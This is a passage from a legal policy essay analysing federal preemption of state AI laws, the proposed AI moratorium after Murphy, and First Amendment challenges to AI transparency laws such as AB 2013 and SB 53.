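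The sports leagues had defended the federal betting law as ordinary preemption. Alito replied that a valid preemption law must rest on a power the Constitution gives Congress, and must regulate private parties instead of states, either by imposing duties on them or by giving them rights. The betting law imposed no general federal ban on sports betting, and it gave nobody a right to offer it.

A federal AI floor has to respect this limit. Congress can require developers to report within 72 hours, regardless of California's fifteen-day deadline. It cannot order California to shorten that deadline, order the state's officials to forward the reports they receive, or make state attorneys general enforce the federal rule. The July FRONTIER Act avoided the enforcement problem by letting attorneys general opt in. Without a well-funded federal office, enforcing a federal minimum would therefore depend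 on attorneys general who choose to do so, especially in the 47 states with no frontier law.

### Whose right is it?

If preemption works by giving private parties rights, a federal ceiling on state rules gives AI developers a right. Suppose Congress barred states from setting deadlines shorter than 72 hours, and a state fined a developer for missing a 24-hour deadline. The developer could use the federal statute to get the fine thrown out in court, much as Gideon used the Sixth Amendment to get his conviction thrown out. A federal floor would allow the stricter state deadline, so the developer would have no such defense.

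| | Incorporated right | Federal ceiling | Federal floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it restrains | Governments | State governments | Developers |
| Whom it protects | The individual | The developer | The public |
| Who can use it in court | The individual | The developer | Government enforcers, unless Congress lets others sue |
| What a state may still do | Protect the individual more | Ask less of developers under its own law | Ask more of developers |

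A federal ceiling on state regulation is closer in legal form to an incorporated right than a federal floor is, because both the ceiling and the right let a private party resist a state. A developer could even describe the ceiling as a floor for its own freedom, since states may give it more freedom by regulating it less.

The White House framework of March 2026 would make AI preemption more like a constitutional right. It would let states enforce laws of "general applicability". According to Just Security, an online law journal, this test has no history in preemption statutes and comes from constitutional law. Under *Employment Division v. Smith* (1990), for example, a state may apply a general drug law to people who use peyote in worship, but it may not single out their religion. The framework would similarly bar states from singling out AI development.

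A federal statute that shields AI developers from state safety laws resembles an incorporated right only in form. Courts protect criminal suspects from the state because the state has far more power than they do. On AI safety, the public is in the weaker position because people outside a company cannot see what its models are doing. Federal minimum standards that states can exceed would protect the public. Courts once used the Due Process Clause to shield businesses from ordinary regulation, as in New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann, where the Supreme Court let Liebmann make ice without an Oklahoma license. The Court abandoned that line of cases in the late 1930s. Congress may still give developers a statutory right against state safety rules, as it gave airlines one against state regulation of fares. But it has to justify that right by the benefits of uniformity, because the incorporation cases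 do not make it fundamental.

### Would a bare moratorium survive *Murphy*?

The ten-year moratorium that the Senate removed from the 2025 budget bill would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws without putting federal rules in their place. Lawyers disagree about whether Congress has the power to do that.

The critics start from *Murphy*'s requirement that preemption regulate private parties. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reads the decision to mean that Congress may not bar states from regulating a subject unless it creates a federal scheme for private conduct. An article in Just Security argues that the moratorium clearly failed this requirement, because its text purported to regulate only the states. Companies would have been freed from state law only as a side effect, and if side effects counted, any order to a state could qualify as preemption.

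In *Moratoria After Murphy*, Riggs defends the moratorium's legality, though he thinks it is bad policy. The Airline Deregulation Act also bars states from enacting certain laws, yet the Court in *Murphy* approved it as a law that gives airlines a right. Riggs argues that a moratorium likewise gives people a right not to be subject to a certain kind of state law. A right also doesn't need an accompanying set of federal rules. The Civil Rights Act of 1866 gave people of every race the same right to make contracts without creating a system for regulating contracts.

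He also imagines a valid federal law that sets rules for drug labels and preempts state ones. Congress later repeals the federal rules but keeps the preemption clause. It is hard to see how removing a company's duties could turn the remaining clause into an order to the states.

A moratorium might leave existing state laws in force and block only new ones. If California banned students from writing essays with AI before the cutoff and Montana tried to do so afterward, only students in Montana would be free to use it, which doesn't look much like a national right. Riggs answers that preemption clauses often depend on the kind of law involved, not on what the person did. The airline statute doesn't give airlines a right to set any fare they like, since a state could still punish an airline that charged customers more because of their race.

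Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, accepts that the moratorium would not have formally commandeered the states but argues that it would have had much the same practical effect. He notes that the Court has never squarely decided a case in which Congress suspended state authority over a new field without supplementing it.

The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which stopped states from taxing internet access, at first for three years, is a partial precedent. Tech Policy Press' *House Moratorium on State AI Laws Is Overbroad, Unproductive, and Likely Unconstitutional* stresses that the tax ban was much shorter and narrower than the AI moratorium, and doubts that even a similar ban would be clearly lawful after *Murphy*. But Congress made the tax ban permanent in 2016, and the last states with an exemption had to stop taxing access in 2020, two years after *Murphy*.

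Riggs probably has the stronger argument. A moratorium is easier to read as a grant of rights than the betting law, because it would lift state restrictions on private people, while the betting law kept them in place. The disagreement is also fairly narrow. The *Just Security* article accepts that an explicit federal right to engage in an activity would be enough, and Riggs suggests making everyone immune from civil liability under new state AI laws. One better-drafted sentence might therefore satisfy most of the critics' legal objection, though it would not address the lack of safety rules. The FRONTIER Act hardly raises the issue, because it would impose duties on developers directly.

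### Incorporated rights in the hands of AI companies

Incorporation already affects state AI laws more directly. The First Amendment restrains governments and not private companies, as The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026) explains. It therefore protects xAI's speech from California but does not protect a user's speech from xAI. A state law that makes a company publish something compels it to speak, and federal courts have been able to review such laws under the First Amendment since *Gitlow*.

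How likely such a law is to survive depends on which of three tests the judge applies. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, set them out:

| Test | When it applies | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* review | Factual disclosures in commercial speech | A reasonable link to a substantial interest, and no undue burden |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Other commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary |
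| Strict scrutiny | Most other compelled speech | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |

Most disclosure laws survive the first test, and few survive the last.

The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised to women injured by a contraceptive device and promised that they would owe no legal fees if they lost, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require him to disclose this because the information was "purely factual and uncontroversial" and would keep clients from being misled. Some judges and companies want to confine the test to misleading advertising. A commentary from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) makes that argument, stressing how much a social media company's reports differ from a lawyer's advertisement.

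The Court narrowed the test in *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*, 2018). California required licensed pregnancy centers, including ones that opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Court ruled five to four that the notice was probably unconstitutional, reasoning that it did not concern the centers' own services and that abortion was "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". Companies can now argue that even a true statement falls outside *Zauderer* if its subject is disputed. Lower courts have accepted this argument in cases with little political controversy, blocking cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk.

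### Facts and opinions in the Ninth Circuit

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, has since roughly distinguished facts about a company's business from opinions on disputed subjects.

California's AB 587 required large social media companies to report to the state twice a year on whether and how their terms of service defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, with statistics on the posts they had flagged. A lower court applied *Zauderer* and let the law stand, but the Ninth Circuit reversed in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). It held that the reports were not commercial speech, because they made each company reveal its opinions on fraught political questions, and that the requirement probably failed strict scrutiny. *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* (2024), a post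 on Eric Goldman's blog, notes that the duty to post terms of service survived because X had not appealed over it.

In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, decided weeks earlier, the same court had blocked a requirement that online services assess how their products might expose children to harmful content and plan to reduce that risk. The judges again objected that the state was making companies give opinions. But in *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit reached the opposite result on an Oregon law about drug prices, treating economic information about particular products on the market as commercial speech.

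On November 9, 2026, the court applied the distinction to two California climate laws. One requires companies with more than $1 billion in revenue to publish their greenhouse gas emissions. The other requires companies with more than $500 million in revenue to publish reports on the financial risks they face from climate change. The Chamber of Commerce and other business groups had sued to block both.

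Two of the three judges allowed the state to require companies to report their own emissions and those from the energy they buy. According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), the two judges compared the figures to product warnings for investors and credited studies finding that such reporting reduced emissions by about 7 to 8 percent. They held that the state probably could not require companies to report the emissions of their suppliers and customers.

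The risk reports fared worst. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that they would have required companies to predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to reputation, and to judge how a company should adapt. The court considered these predictions and judgments value-laden opinions on a contested subject, expressed within a framework the state had chosen. The ruling is preliminary, and WilmerHale thinks further review is likely.

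### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

xAI's suit against AB 2013, California's law on training-data summaries, relies on two incorporated rights. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, describes the company's claims that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation and forces it to speak. The states have had to pay for property they take since the railroad case of 1897.

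On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI's request to block California's AI training data law. The trade-secret claim failed at this stage because xAI had not identified its secrets specifically enough, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. Bernal also found that the training data summaries required by the law were probably commercial speech, because they help people choose between competing models. xAI argued that the state was really trying to root out bias in training data, but Bernal answered that the law does not require companies to disclose anything about bias.

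However, the judge applied intermediate scrutiny instead of the more lenient *Zauderer* test, and found it too early to decide whether the law required more than necessary. He also warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" as the case developed.

xAI asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse him on November 18, and the court had published no decision by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* The climate ruling should help California. Which datasets a company used to train its own model is a question of fact about its own operations, much like how much carbon dioxide came out of its chimneys.

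### What this means for SB 53

No developer appears to have challenged SB 53 on free-speech grounds. If one did, its different duties would probably not share the same fate.

| Duty under SB 53 | Closest case | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | A company's own emissions | Good |
| Publish the safety policies it already has | Terms of service in *X Corp.* | Fairly good |
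| Publish its assessment of catastrophic risk and the thresholds it considers dangerous | Climate-risk reports | Uncertain |
| Follow its published framework | None, since this is mainly a rule about conduct | Good |

A developer could build a strong argument on the third row. The legislature defined the category of "catastrophic risk," informed people disagree about how large the risk is, and any assessment of it is a prediction. The danger also often depends on what a malicious user might do, and the court was skeptical of making companies report on the conduct of others. The law requires more than publishing an existing policy, because a large developer that has no thresholds must create them.

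California has good answers. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it approaches these subjects, but not to agree that the risk is serious. A company could publish its view that catastrophe is very unlikely. The framework also describes the company's own product and safety measures, which matter to the businesses that buy access to its models, so it is more closely connected to commerce than a social network's opinion of what counts as racism. I expect a court would treat most of the framework as commercial speech, but I am less confident about the risk assessments.

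Even then, California would have to show under intermediate scrutiny that publication directly advances public safety. It had studies for the climate law that measured how reporting affects emissions, but nobody has measured whether a published framework makes an AI model safer.

Strict scrutiny would have the perverse effect of encouraging direct regulation over disclosure. In the climate case, the court suggested that the state could have regulated emissions directly instead of compelling companies to speak. The AI equivalent would be for California to decide how safe a model must be, which would burden developers much more than having to post a document. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53 partly because SB 53 relied on transparency. If a company defeated the transparency rules in court, California might replace them with something closer to SB 1047.

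The state could also collect frameworks without publishing them. That would weaken a speech claim, though not eliminate it, since the reports in *X Corp.* went to the state too. But the public could not then compare what companies promise with what they do.

Regulating AI at the federal level would not avoid these First Amendment challenges, because the amendment limits Congress as much as it limits the states. The July FRONTIER Act would also make developers publish safety frameworks, so a developer could bring much the same case against it. If the developer won, a state might want to try a narrower law requiring developers to disclose only facts. Section 9 would still bar the state from doing so unless the court struck down that section as well. Congress could prevent this by specifying that preemption of a state duty ends whenever a court blocks the federal duty that replaced it.
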